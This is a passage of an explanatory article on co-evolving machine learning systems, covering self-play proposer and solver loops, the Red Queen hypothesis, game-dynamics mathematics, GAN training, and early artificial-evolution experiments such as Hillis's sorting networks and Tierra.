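# Cognitive food chains and Red Queen arms races among co-evolving machine learning systems

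## What are cognitive food chains and Red Queen arms races?

Cognitive food chains and Red Queen arms races are ideas from biology used to describe machine learning systems that adapt to one another. In a cognitive food chain, a system learns from other systems, increasingly from their tasks, answers and mistakes. If those other systems change in response, a Red Queen arms race can follow. This mutual adaptation can make the systems more capable, but it can also cycle without progress or ruin them.

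Suppose one language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) writes mathematics problems, and another attempts them and learns from its successful attempts. Its developers publish the solutions, and a different team trains a third model on them. *Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. A large model, the Teacher, checks the work of a smaller one, the Solver, which makes eight attempts at each problem. When an attempt fails, the Teacher writes a new version of the problem that targets the error and adds it to the pool with a reference solution. The pool began with 100 questions, though the Solver had already received ordinary training on 1,500 others. Over three stages, the Solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.9 to 56.1 percent. The same model reached 40.7 percent when it trained on a fixed collection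 of synthetic questions.

Wang and colleagues trained another model, the Generator, to imitate how the Teacher writes problems, then used its questions, paired with answers, to train a separate student. The student averaged 37.72 percent, against 37.13 percent when the questions came from the model that served as Teacher. The gap is small, but the Generator is only about a seventh of the Teacher's size. In this system, the Solver's failures change the problems, which in turn change the Solver, but the Teacher is never trained and the student's results don't affect the other models.

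### Three feeding relations

The phrase "cognitive food chain" has no settled meaning. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, applies it to a proposed artificial world of very small neural networks, with 5 to 50 nodes each. Some networks feed on raw data streams, and others on the compressed signals that their neighbours emit. The proposal has not yet been tested. A broader definition, which also covers systems that people already train, is a chain in which learned systems improve by using the outputs, tasks or weaknesses of other learned systems.

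The members of such a chain can be related in three ways. One is direct contest, in which two systems play against each other and each learns from the other's weaknesses. Board games are a familiar example.

One system, the proposer (some papers call it a challenger), sets tasks or tests on which another, the solver, trains. The proposer may be a fixed model, like the Teacher above, or it may learn too. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes a common scheme in which both roles start as copies of one model and take turns training. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver's answers are about half consistent, so it has to find new questions as the solver improves.

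The remaining relation is training on another system's output, as the student does with the Generator's questions and answers. This can happen without rivalry, and the influence often runs only one way. In *Socratic-Geo* (2026), a system for geometry problems, an image model trains on diagrams that a Teacher has drawn for a Solver, but it has no effect on either of them. Co-evolution requires two or more populations or learners to change, each altering what counts as success for the others, so this one-way feeding does not qualify. It can become co-evolution if the image model's pictures later enter the training data of the models it learned from.

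### The Red Queen and the arms race

In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly its success at leaving descendants in the conditions where it lives. Selection is the process by which inherited traits that go with higher fitness become more common. Other species are a large part of any organism's conditions, so a species can lose fitness without changing, because another species has improved.

The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen built a hypothesis on this in 1973, to explain a pattern in extinctions. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he had data on how long 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted. He wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises with age, as *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* recounts, and found that it does not. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*,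 writes the pattern as

N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) the number still alive after time t, and λ a constant rate of extinction. Half of the species are gone after a time of ln 2/λ. If that time is five million years, a quarter remain after ten million, and a species that has already lasted ten million years has the same even chance of surviving the next five million as a newcomer. The rate does differ between groups. Early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones, to take an example from Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a close reading of Van Valen's paper.

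This is odd if evolution improves organisms, since an old lineage has had longer to adapt. Van Valen proposed that a species' surroundings, including its competitors, predators and parasites, keep getting worse for it at a steady average rate. He treated evolution as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is another's loss, so every species adapts without improving its odds of survival. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do ...".

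The extinction law has held up less well than the mechanism. Van Valen, answering early critics in *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, conceded only that he had been a little too lenient about poor data. But Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, call the law controversial and its fossil support questionable. Nautilus' *What does evolutionary age have to do with a species extinction* (2025) reports a study of 20,000 shark and ray fossils in which younger species were more likely to die out. Solé notes that a constant rate still fits some well-preserved groups. Biologists kept the idea that conflict between living things can drive evolution without any change in climate or geology. Occam's Typewriter points out that species may still improve while their chances of survival stay the same. Similarly, two chess programs that improve at the same pace will each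 keep winning about half their games against each other.

In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described this kind of conflict between particular opponents in *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in predators changes the selection on prey. The prey then evolve a counter-adaptation, which changes the selection on the predators, and this may lead to runaway escalation. The two sides seldom face equal pressure, and the side under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Dawkins and Krebs named this the life-dinner principle, after a fable in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. They listed four possible outcomes of a race. One side may drive the other extinct. One may reach its optimum and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at an optimum, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the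 race may cycle indefinitely.

*How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* distinguishes two ways biologists now use "Red Queen". In the first, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, that type declines, a rare type takes its place, and old types can return. In the second, each new improvement spreads through the whole population and replaces what was there before. The difference matters for machines because only the second suggests growing ability. "Red Queen dynamics" is best used as the broad term for continual adaptation that is needed only to hold one's position against rivals who also adapt. An arms race is the special case in which both sides become more capable by a measure outside the contest.

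Changes in population size are also distinct from changes in traits. The classic predator-prey equations describe how many foxes and rabbits there are, and both numbers can rise and fall forever without any rabbit getting faster. In the simulations of *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space*, by contrast, selection drives the traits of competing species through a cycle without any underlying cycle in population size. For a machine learning system, population size might mean the number of copies in use or the system's share of the text on the web, and both can grow greatly without the model learning anything.

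### How a learning system can count as an evolving population

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training step runs the network on some examples, scores the result, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the network makes its own attempts, and a reward indicates how good each one was. A generative model, such as a language model, learns the patterns in a collection of texts or images well enough to produce new ones. In self-play, a system learns from contests or tasks supplied by copies of itself, its past versions, or itself in another role. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces the use of self-play in language models back to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*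 (2025), a single model acts as both solver and challenger, and a special prompt switches it to the challenger role.

Zare, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, reduces evolution to three ingredients that do not depend on biology: variation, selection among the variants, and retention of the selected ones. Each of these kinds of learner has a version of all three.

| Learner | What varies | What selects | What carries over |
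|---|---|---|---|
| Population of programs | The programs' code | Scores against rivals or test problems | The best programs and their modified copies |
| Network in reinforcement learning | The network's attempts | Reward | Weights that make rewarded attempts more likely |
| Generative model that learns from generated data | Texts or images | The rule for admission to the training pool | The next training set, and the weights that result from it |
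| System in self-play | Successive versions or roles | Results against the other versions or roles | The current version, and any stored past ones |

The biological analogy fits populations of programs most closely. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to rewrite two such populations. Programs in one plan delivery routes and similar tours, while programs in the other generate routing problems meant to be hard for the first. In this system, fitness is a score and the survivors are program files.

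In a single network, the population consists of behaviours. If three of eight attempts at a problem succeed, a training step makes attempts like those three more frequent and the others rarer, much as selection changes the frequency of a trait. But a training step follows a calculated direction of improvement, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. A network's behaviours also share the same weights, so strengthening one can alter others that nobody tested.

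### Five possible outcomes

When such learners adapt to each other, the result may be escalation, cycling, stasis, disengagement or collapse. Escalation is the arms race defined above, and demonstrating it requires a measure from outside the training loop. The Solver in *Socratic-Zero* meets this standard because it improved on benchmarks that were not part of the loop, but the Teacher stayed fixed, so only one side escalated.

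In cycling, opponents return to earlier strategies, so each change beats the current rival but brings no lasting progress. Cycling arises easily in intransitive contests such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same opponents can both escalate and cycle. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium and a virus that escalated for a long time in the laboratory, the bacterium becoming more resistant and the virus more infectious. Resistance increasingly reduced the bacterium's fitness, which eventually slowed it down, and the pair switched to a continual turnover of types. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, they cycled from the start.

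In stasis, the pair has reached a fixed point, where another round of training changes neither side. The fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out. A pair can be close to stasis even while it looks active. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a challenger that combines several problems of medium difficulty into one task, which the solver passes only by solving them all. By adjusting the number of problems in the task, the challenger can keep its reward at the maximum while covering only a narrow range of problems.

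Disengagement sets in when one side becomes so dominant that results no longer distinguish better rivals from worse ones, and selection stops. The Solver in *Socratic-Zero* learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, so a problem that it solves eight times out of eight gives it nothing to compare. For the opposite case, eight failures, Wang and colleagues add the reference solution as the one right answer. Their Generator has a similar protection. Each example problem in its training carries the weight

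U = exp(−(s − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

where s is the share of the Solver's attempts that succeed. The weight is 1 when half of them do, and falls to about 0.04 for a problem that the Solver always or never solves.

Collapse is a loss of quality or diversity that the systems once had. The best-known form, model collapse, occurs over successive generations of models trained on generated data, though authors define it in different ways. Loops of proposers and solvers can decline in a different way. In the scheme that *Questioning the Questions* describes, the solver's training treats the answer its own attempts agree on as correct. If that answer is wrong, or the question has no answer, training reinforces the error. A data gate, the rule that decides which generated examples may enter the training pool, admits only questions on which the solver's answers are moderately consistent. But consistent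 answers can still be wrong. To establish correctness, the loop needs an anchor, a source of correctness that the co-evolving systems cannot change, such as program execution or human labels.

### Where the biological comparison fails

Training on data doesn't use it up. Many models can learn from the same published solution, whereas a rabbit eaten by one fox can't feed another. Van Valen's zero-sum game was over energy, as in the title of his later paper, *Evolution as a zero-sum game for energy*, and energy that one organism uses is unavailable to the rest. Machine learning systems can share data, but computing power and customers are limited. In the artificial world that Zare proposes, units run on a budget called energy, but a consumer takes nothing from the producer whose signals it reads, and the two affect each other mainly by competing for space. Training rewards need not be zero-sum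 either. In *J-Zero* (2026), a system with a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge, the Challenger gains when the Solver does badly but also has to keep its tasks varied and well formed, so the game is adversarial but not strictly zero-sum. Copying also spreads mistakes, because the same wrong answer can enter any number of training sets.

The Red Queen hypothesis was meant to explain extinction, which has no firm counterpart among machines. Developers can restore a model exactly from a backup. They can also keep an archive of past opponents or solutions and test new ones against it. A strategy that has vanished from the current population can therefore still exert pressure on it, whereas natural populations rarely meet their opponents' ancestors.

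Developers also decide which models train at all. The rabbit's advantage over the fox comes from what each stands to lose, but in machine learning developers largely set the pressure on each side. *J-Zero* holds the Challenger and the Judge fixed while the Solver trains, and *Socratic-Zero* never trains its Teacher. A developer who sees one side pulling ahead can slow it down, change its reward or stop the run. Zare would give up most of this control. The researcher would set the costs and the data, and units that ran out of energy would dissolve. Zare concedes that such a world might favour units that memorise short patterns and do little else. The food chain is supposed to prevent this by making every unit's surroundings change as its neighbours evolve, but Zare leaves the planned experiments to test whether it would.

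## What does the mathematics predict when two learners adapt to each other?

The simplest models of two parties that respond to each other predict endless cycles. Models need further assumptions to predict growth or settling to rest, and the outcome can depend on small details, such as whether the two learners move at the same time or take turns.

### Predators and prey

The classic model is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at separately in the 1920s. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

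dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Without foxes, rabbits multiply at rate a. Without rabbits, foxes die off at rate c. The two meet in proportion to xy, and b and d set how much each meeting costs the rabbits and benefits the foxes. Both populations hold steady at the fixed point x = c/d, y = a/b. With a = c = 1, b = 0.1 and d = 0.02, that means 50 rabbits and 10 foxes. From any other mixed starting point the numbers go round: plentiful rabbits feed more foxes, the foxes thin out the rabbits, the foxes starve, and the rabbits recover.

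The cycle closes exactly, because the quantity

V = dx − c ln x + by − a ln y

never changes. Its rate of change is (dx − c)(a − by) + (by − a)(dx − c), and the two terms cancel. V is lowest at the fixed point, and each higher value corresponds to one closed loop around it. If a hard winter kills half the rabbits, the populations move to a different loop and stay there. Fioretti (2020), in *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole*, calls these loops a limit cycle, but a limit cycle draws neighbouring paths towards itself, and a constant V rules that out.

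Hunting skill appears only in b and d, which are constants, so the cycling improves neither species. If foxes became twice as good at hunting, so that both b and d doubled, the fixed point would have half as many rabbits and half as many foxes, so population sizes are a poor guide to skill. An arms race would require b and d to change, as they in effect do when simulated predators and prey train by reinforcement learning.

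### Rock, paper, scissors

The replicator equation describes strategies instead of head counts. A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, uᵢ its payoff and ū the average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock earns the share of scissors minus the share of paper. The average payoff is zero, since every win is someone else's loss. Writing r, p and s for the three shares gives

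dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

If half the population plays rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, paper spreads because rock is common. Scissors then spread because paper is common, and then rock returns. If r, p and s are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors, their growth rates are s − p, r − s and p − r. These add up to zero, so the product rps stays constant, here at 0.03. The population never reaches an even mix, which would require a product of 1/27, or about 0.037. It also never loses a strategy, since the product would then be zero.

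The shares can also be the probabilities with which a single learner picks each strategy, which makes the replicator equation a learning rule. It belongs to a family called "follow the regularised leader", in which a learner keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and favours the highest totals, with a penalty that usually keeps some probability on the others. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses two such learners playing a zero-sum game in continuous time. Its main theorem shows that if the game has a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone) that gives every option some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

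The proof shows that a conserved quantity, similar to V, keeps each path within bounds, and that the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point. The result holds even if the two learners use different penalties, and it extends to networks of zero-sum contests. If no equilibrium uses every option, the learners gradually stop playing the unused ones and keep cycling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side always plays one particular option.

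These learners do very well by the usual measure, regret, which is the average amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed the learner. Their regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and their average play approaches equilibrium. But a developer usually keeps the latest version of a system, and in these games the latest version may be as easy to beat as the first.

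### Learning by small steps

Neural networks learn in separate steps, which changes the prediction. Take two learners with one adjustable number each and the score f(x, y) = xy. One controls x and wants the score low, and the other controls y and wants it high. The slope of the score is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both learners take a step of size h at the same moment, then

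x_new = x − hy

y_new = y + hx

The equilibrium is (0, 0), where both slopes vanish. Squaring the two lines and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (x² − 2hxy + h²y²) + (y² + 2hxy + h²x²) = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h². *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives the same factor. With h = 0.1 the factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has been multiplied by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Taking 1,000 steps with h = 0.01 still increases the distance by about 5 percent. No schedule of step sizes can bring the learners closer to equilibrium, because 1 + h² is never below 1.

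In continuous time, the limit of ever smaller steps, the learners move in a circle, so the distance stays constant. A finite step instead follows the tangent to the circle and ends outside it, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*.

Taking turns removes the drift. If the second learner responds to x_new instead of x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays constant, so the path lies on an ellipse for any h below 2. Bailey and colleagues prove the general version for games in which the score is linear in each side's strategy. The learners still never reach (0, 0), but the average of all their positions so far approaches it. Gidel and colleagues show that even the average diverges when the learners step simultaneously.

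Reaching the equilibrium takes some form of anticipation. In the extragradient method, both learners take a trial step, measure the slopes there, return to where they were, and take the real step with those slopes:

x_new = x − h(y + hx)

y_new = y + h(x − hy)

The extra terms, −h²x and −h²y, pull the learners towards the centre. Each step multiplies their squared distance from the centre by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is below 1 whenever h is below 1. Each step needs two slope calculations. Optimistic steps need only one, because each learner estimates its next slope as twice its current slope minus its previous one, and uses that estimate to take the step. The table shows what happens to learners who start at (1, 0) and take 100 steps of size 0.1. The optimistic learners take an ordinary first step.

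| How the learners move | Long-run behaviour | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time (for the same total time) | Circle | 1 |
| Simultaneous steps | Outward spiral | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | Ellipse | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient steps | Inward spiral | 0.61 |
| Optimistic steps | Inward spiral | 0.61 |

The two anticipating methods do equally well here, but the extragradient method needs both sides to make their trial steps together, which opponents have little reason to do. An optimistic learner uses only its own past slopes, though the convergence result assumes that its opponent learns the same way.

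### Generative adversarial networks

Much of this work was a response to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. GANs were a leading way to produce realistic images for several years, until diffusion models largely displaced them. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random noise into images and learns to fool the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The real images are an anchor, since neither network can change them. Researchers hoped the networks would reach an equilibrium where generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, but training was often unstable.

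*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a GAN that has to learn only an average. In one dimension, the real data are numbers with average v, the generator's numbers have average θ, and the discriminator has a single weight w. The score is w(v − θ), which is the xy game with x = v − θ and y = w. If the generated numbers are too low, the discriminator learns to treat high numbers as real, so w rises and the generator raises θ. When θ reaches v, w is at its largest, so θ overshoots.

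Daskalakis and colleagues simulated the two-dimensional version with a true average of (3, 4) and a cap on the discriminator's weights. Ordinary simultaneous steps kept cycling around the answer. Several standard remedies, including momentum and extra training for the discriminator, narrowed the cycle without ending it. Optimistic steps converged on (3, 4). On a harder task using CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, an optimistic version of the widely used training method Adam scored higher than ordinary Adam.

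*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) reports that most people who trained GANs updated the networks in turn, even though much of the theory concerned simultaneous updates. Bailey and colleagues point out that taking turns also saves memory, because the program doesn't need to store a network's previous state.

Cycling in a full GAN can appear as changes in the generator's output. In mode collapse, the generator makes only a few of the kinds of image in the data. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) connects outward spirals with both mode collapse and cycling from one kind of image to another. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) trained a small GAN with simultaneous steps on data that formed 16 clusters in a square grid. The generator first collapsed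 onto some of the clusters and later switched between them.

### What produces growth, cycles or rest

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a general account of when learners circle. Each learner tries to reduce its own loss by following that loss's slope downhill. A square table of numbers records how each slope changes when any learner moves. Any such table splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, whose mirror-image entries have opposite signs.

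If only the symmetric part is present, the learners in effect descend a single shared surface and settle at a low point if there is one. If only the antisymmetric part is present, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations that describe planetary orbits. In continuous time, such a game has a conserved quantity, so the learners circle. The xy game is purely antisymmetric because raising y increases the slope of x's loss, while raising x lowers the slope of y's loss by the same amount.

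Most games mix pull and rotation. One example in the paper has losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, which combine a weak pull towards the centre with a rotation ten times as strong. In continuous time, the pull is enough to bring the learners to the centre. When they update simultaneously in steps of size h, each step multiplies their squared distance from the centre by (1 − h)² + 100h², which is below 1 only when h is less than 2/101, or about 0.02. In Balduzzi and colleagues' tests, the learners converged very slowly at a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. A developer who saw only the larger steps might wrongly conclude that the game has no resting point.

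Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, uses the antisymmetric part to calculate an extra push that turns the rotation inward. The small GAN learned all 16 clusters with this adjustment. The adjustment can make a learner increase its own loss, which Balduzzi and colleagues accept because their aim is a good generator. A developer who trains both networks can make the same choice, but competing companies have no reason to accept a higher loss.

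None of the games so far contains anything like skill. The simplest one that does has the score p − q, where p is one side's skill and q the other's. Each side gains by improving, whatever the other does, so both skills rise steadily and equal rivals stay level. This is a pure arms race, and it is zero-sum. If the first side also controls y and the second side x, and the score becomes p − q + xy, then in continuous time both skills still rise while x and y cycle. The score only oscillates, exactly as it would if neither side had improved, so showing an arms race requires a measure from outside the contest. The model also assumes that skill can keep rising without becoming harder to gain, which few real tasks allow.

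### Learners that extrapolate and landscapes that recover

In a recent model that changes the usual assumptions about predators and prey, Fioretti simulated individual wolves and sheep. Each run started with 50 wolves and 100 sheep that never ran out of food, and each version of the model was run 1,000 times. In the basic version, the endless cycles that the equations predict almost never appeared. Both species went extinct in about 41 percent of runs, only the sheep survived in about 59 percent, and both survived in 0.3 percent. A simulated population can't recover once it reaches zero, whereas the equations allow a population to fall to a tiny fraction of an animal and then grow back.

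Fioretti then had the animals extrapolate, reproducing in proportion to the change in the other species' numbers over the last five steps. When only the wolves did this, the species coexisted in about 91 percent of runs. When only the sheep did, both died out in more than 99 percent. When both did, they coexisted in about 80 percent, and their numbers usually oscillated around a rising trend. In those runs, the average number of wolves rose from 50 to about 49,500 within 300 steps, and the average number of sheep from 100 to about 7,450.

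Anticipation brought the learners to rest in the xy game, but here it made the populations explode. The difference probably lies in the birth rules, which make each species breed faster when the other becomes more numerous. The populations grow, but no animal becomes a better hunter or harder to catch. The results also depend on the settings. Coexistence fell to 54 percent when the wolves alone extrapolated over seven steps instead of five.

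Heyde and Mahadevan (2026), in *Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes*, model a population that wears out whatever currently makes it successful. Each possible trait has a share n of the population and a fitness u, which depends on a resource. Both add up to 1 across all traits, and φ is the population's average fitness:

dn/dt = n(u − φ)

du/dt = −εu(n − φ)

The first line is the replicator equation. In the second, crowded traits lose fitness and deserted ones regain it, at a speed set by ε. If ε is zero, average fitness can only rise, at a rate equal to σ², the variance of fitness in the population. Otherwise it changes at the rate σ² − εω², where ω² measures how unevenly the population uses the resource. Average fitness therefore falls whenever εω² exceeds σ², even though selection always favours the fitter traits.

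With two traits, the population and the resource follow closed loops, and there is again a conserved quantity. With three, the motion can be chaotic. When the trait is continuous, such as body size, and fitness starts out the same everywhere, the population uses up the resource at its current position. This creates fitness slopes on both sides, and the population splits into two groups that move up them in opposite directions. The groups keep moving because they keep depleting the resource behind them. Their speed grows roughly with the square root of ε until ε reaches about 0.4, then falls because the resource disappears too fast to leave much of a slope. With two continuous traits, the population can travel in wide loops, which Heyde and Mahadevan compare to a Penrose staircase, an optical illusion in which a climber goes up forever and returns to the same step.

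Since the total resource is fixed, this climbing produces no overall gain. The model leaves out mutation and chance, and the paper does not apply it to machine learning. It does suggest that a proposer and a solver can cycle through the same problems only if the solver forgets. A problem loses its training value once the solver has mastered it, much as a crowded trait loses fitness, and regains that value only if the solver forgets how to solve it. This cycle can continue indefinitely if the solver keeps forgetting, but a solver that remembers pushes the proposer towards new problems.

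### Which assumptions fail for trained networks

A perfect cycle requires an exact balance, and even a slight pull towards or away from the centre turns it into a spiral. In the xy game neither learner's loss has any curvature of its own, but the losses of neural networks curve in many directions, and their slopes are estimated from small batches of data. Daskalakis and colleagues found that optimistic steps still worked in their simple GAN if the batches were reasonably large. The game also may not be zero-sum, because the most common form of GAN gave the generator a different loss to speed up early learning. Gidel and colleagues add that with losses this irregular, an equilibrium may not even exist.

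In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether GANs behave as the simple games predict. They trained two common kinds of GAN on three datasets, ranging from a mixture of two bell curves to CIFAR10, and calculated the eigenvalues of the table of slope changes near the end of training. The real part of an eigenvalue shows whether the networks are pulled towards a resting point, and the imaginary part shows how strongly they rotate around it. Rotation was present in every case, as the simple games predict. But most of the networks had also reached a stable point, which is impossible with ordinary steps in the pure xy game. Berard and colleagues mainly report results for a version of Adam with extragradient steps. Plain gradient descent was unstable even on the bell curves, and they suspect rotation was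 the cause.

The stable points were not even local Nash equilibria. In every case the generator could have reduced its loss by moving in some direction if the discriminator had stayed fixed. Berard and colleagues use a small example to show how such a point can be stable. When the generator starts to move in a direction that lowers its loss, the discriminator's response changes the loss surface so that moving further in that direction raises the loss. They compare this to a ball that stays in the middle of a saddle because the saddle is spinning. The generators performed well at these points, so a pair of networks can settle into a useful state that does not meet the standard definition of equilibrium.

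Even when two networks reach a stable state, their losses don't show whether either has become more capable, because each network's loss depends on how good the other currently is. Balduzzi and colleagues list the lack of any measure of progress among the basic problems of learning in games. GAN researchers turned to outside scores, such as the inception score for images, which Balduzzi and colleagues considered no substitute for looking at the images themselves.

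## Do competing populations of programs drive each other to greater ability?

Competing populations can drive each other to greater ability, but in most of the early experiments competition alone was not enough. Since about 1990, researchers have tested the question by evolving small programs with and without a rival population and comparing the results. If the programs have a task with a right answer, such as sorting numbers, researchers can compare their performance without reference to the rival.

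### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two particular positions if they are in the wrong order. Sorting three numbers takes three comparisons: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Shorter networks take less work to sort a list.

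In 1962 Bose and Nelson described a network that sorts 16 numbers with 65 comparisons, and conjectured that none could use fewer. Others reduced this to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969 Green designed one with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time on a grid, where each mated with its neighbours. Every network had between 60 and 120 comparisons. The first 32 came from an opening that most of the best human designs share, and the rest started random. A network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population reproduced. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

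The populations had settled on reasonable networks that could get better only by first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list, so a three-number network needs only eight tests. Without its last comparison, the network above still passes seven of them and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A network for 16 numbers needs 65,536 tests, and a random sample can easily miss the few that expose a flaw.

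Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. A second population, the parasites, lived on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network at its location failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it spread, and the flawed design lost its advantage. The best network evolved this way had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best evolved without parasites and one more than Green's. Populations with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, whereas those with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands.

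The number of comparisons is a good measure of progress because neither population can change what counts as a sorted list. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Hillis reports the best networks but not how many runs produced them. The runs with parasites could also continue for longer, because a few evolved tests replaced many random ones. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but does not give the results. Hard and varied tests might have been enough to produce the improvement, even if they had not evolved in response to the networks.

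### Parasites that nobody designed

In Tierra, a simulated computer that Ray (1991) introduced in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, parasites arose by mutation, whereas Hillis had designed their role in advance. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself and placed one copy in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. Random errors produced variants. When the memory was about 80 percent full, the system began to delete programs, starting with those that were old or made many errors. Tierra did not score programs, so a program succeeded by leaving more copies.

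The original program in Tierra measured its own length by looking for markers at its beginning and end. A single altered bit could turn the marker for its copying routine into an end marker. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the copying routine. Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could run each other's code, so the offspring reproduced by using a neighbour's copying routine. These parasites reproduced almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much to copy, as Ray (1996) explains in *parasites*.

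Resistant hosts followed, many of them 79 instructions long. In Ray's pictures of one arms race, parasites become so common that ordinary hosts grow rare, and then immune hosts fill the memory and nearly eliminate the parasites. In other runs, a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the immunity, although 14 other parasites of the same length failed against the same host. Some hosts became hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took control of its processor and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites extinct. The hyper-parasites' descendants came to rely on neighbours of their own kind to reproduce, and cheats as short as 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation.

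These events look like an arms race, but most of the adaptations were ways to use a neighbour or avoid being used. The 45-instruction parasite cannot copy itself alone, so outside the contest it is less capable than the program it came from. Tierra's programs did become more efficient. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports runs that favoured small programs, in which the shortest self-copying program shrank to 22 instructions and the processor steps needed for one copy fell from 839 to 146. In a longer run, a program evolved to save time by copying three instructions on each pass through its loop, a technique human programmers also use. But the runs that favoured small programs stopped improving at different lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions, and Ray did not repeat them without parasites, so the gains in efficiency may have had little to do with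 rivalry.

Ray compared diversity with and without a parasite. With mutation switched off, 20 size classes of host competed over a run of 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest survived. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 size classes survived, including the parasite. The numbers of the original program and this parasite also rose and fell much as the Lotka-Volterra equations predict, though neither program changed.

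### Robots that chase and robots that flee

Nolfi and Floreano asked whether arms races arise in artificial evolution in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998). They simulated pairs of small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view and a top speed of 80 millimetres per second. The prey had no camera but could go twice as fast. Each robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of three to four centimetres, which left blind spots at the rear left and rear right.

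Each robot's controller was a small neural network. It had two output units, one for each wheel, which combined the sensor signals with the outputs from the previous step. The predator's network had 32 adjustable numbers and the prey's had 22. Evolution set these numbers but did not change the network's layout.

The predator won a contest if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey won. The winner scored 1 and the loser 0. Each population had 100 robots, and each robot faced the best opponents from the ten previous generations. The top 20 then each produced five mutated copies. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time, and afterwards matched the best robot of every generation against the best opponents from every other generation. In an arms race, later robots should beat earlier opponents, but on average they did no better.

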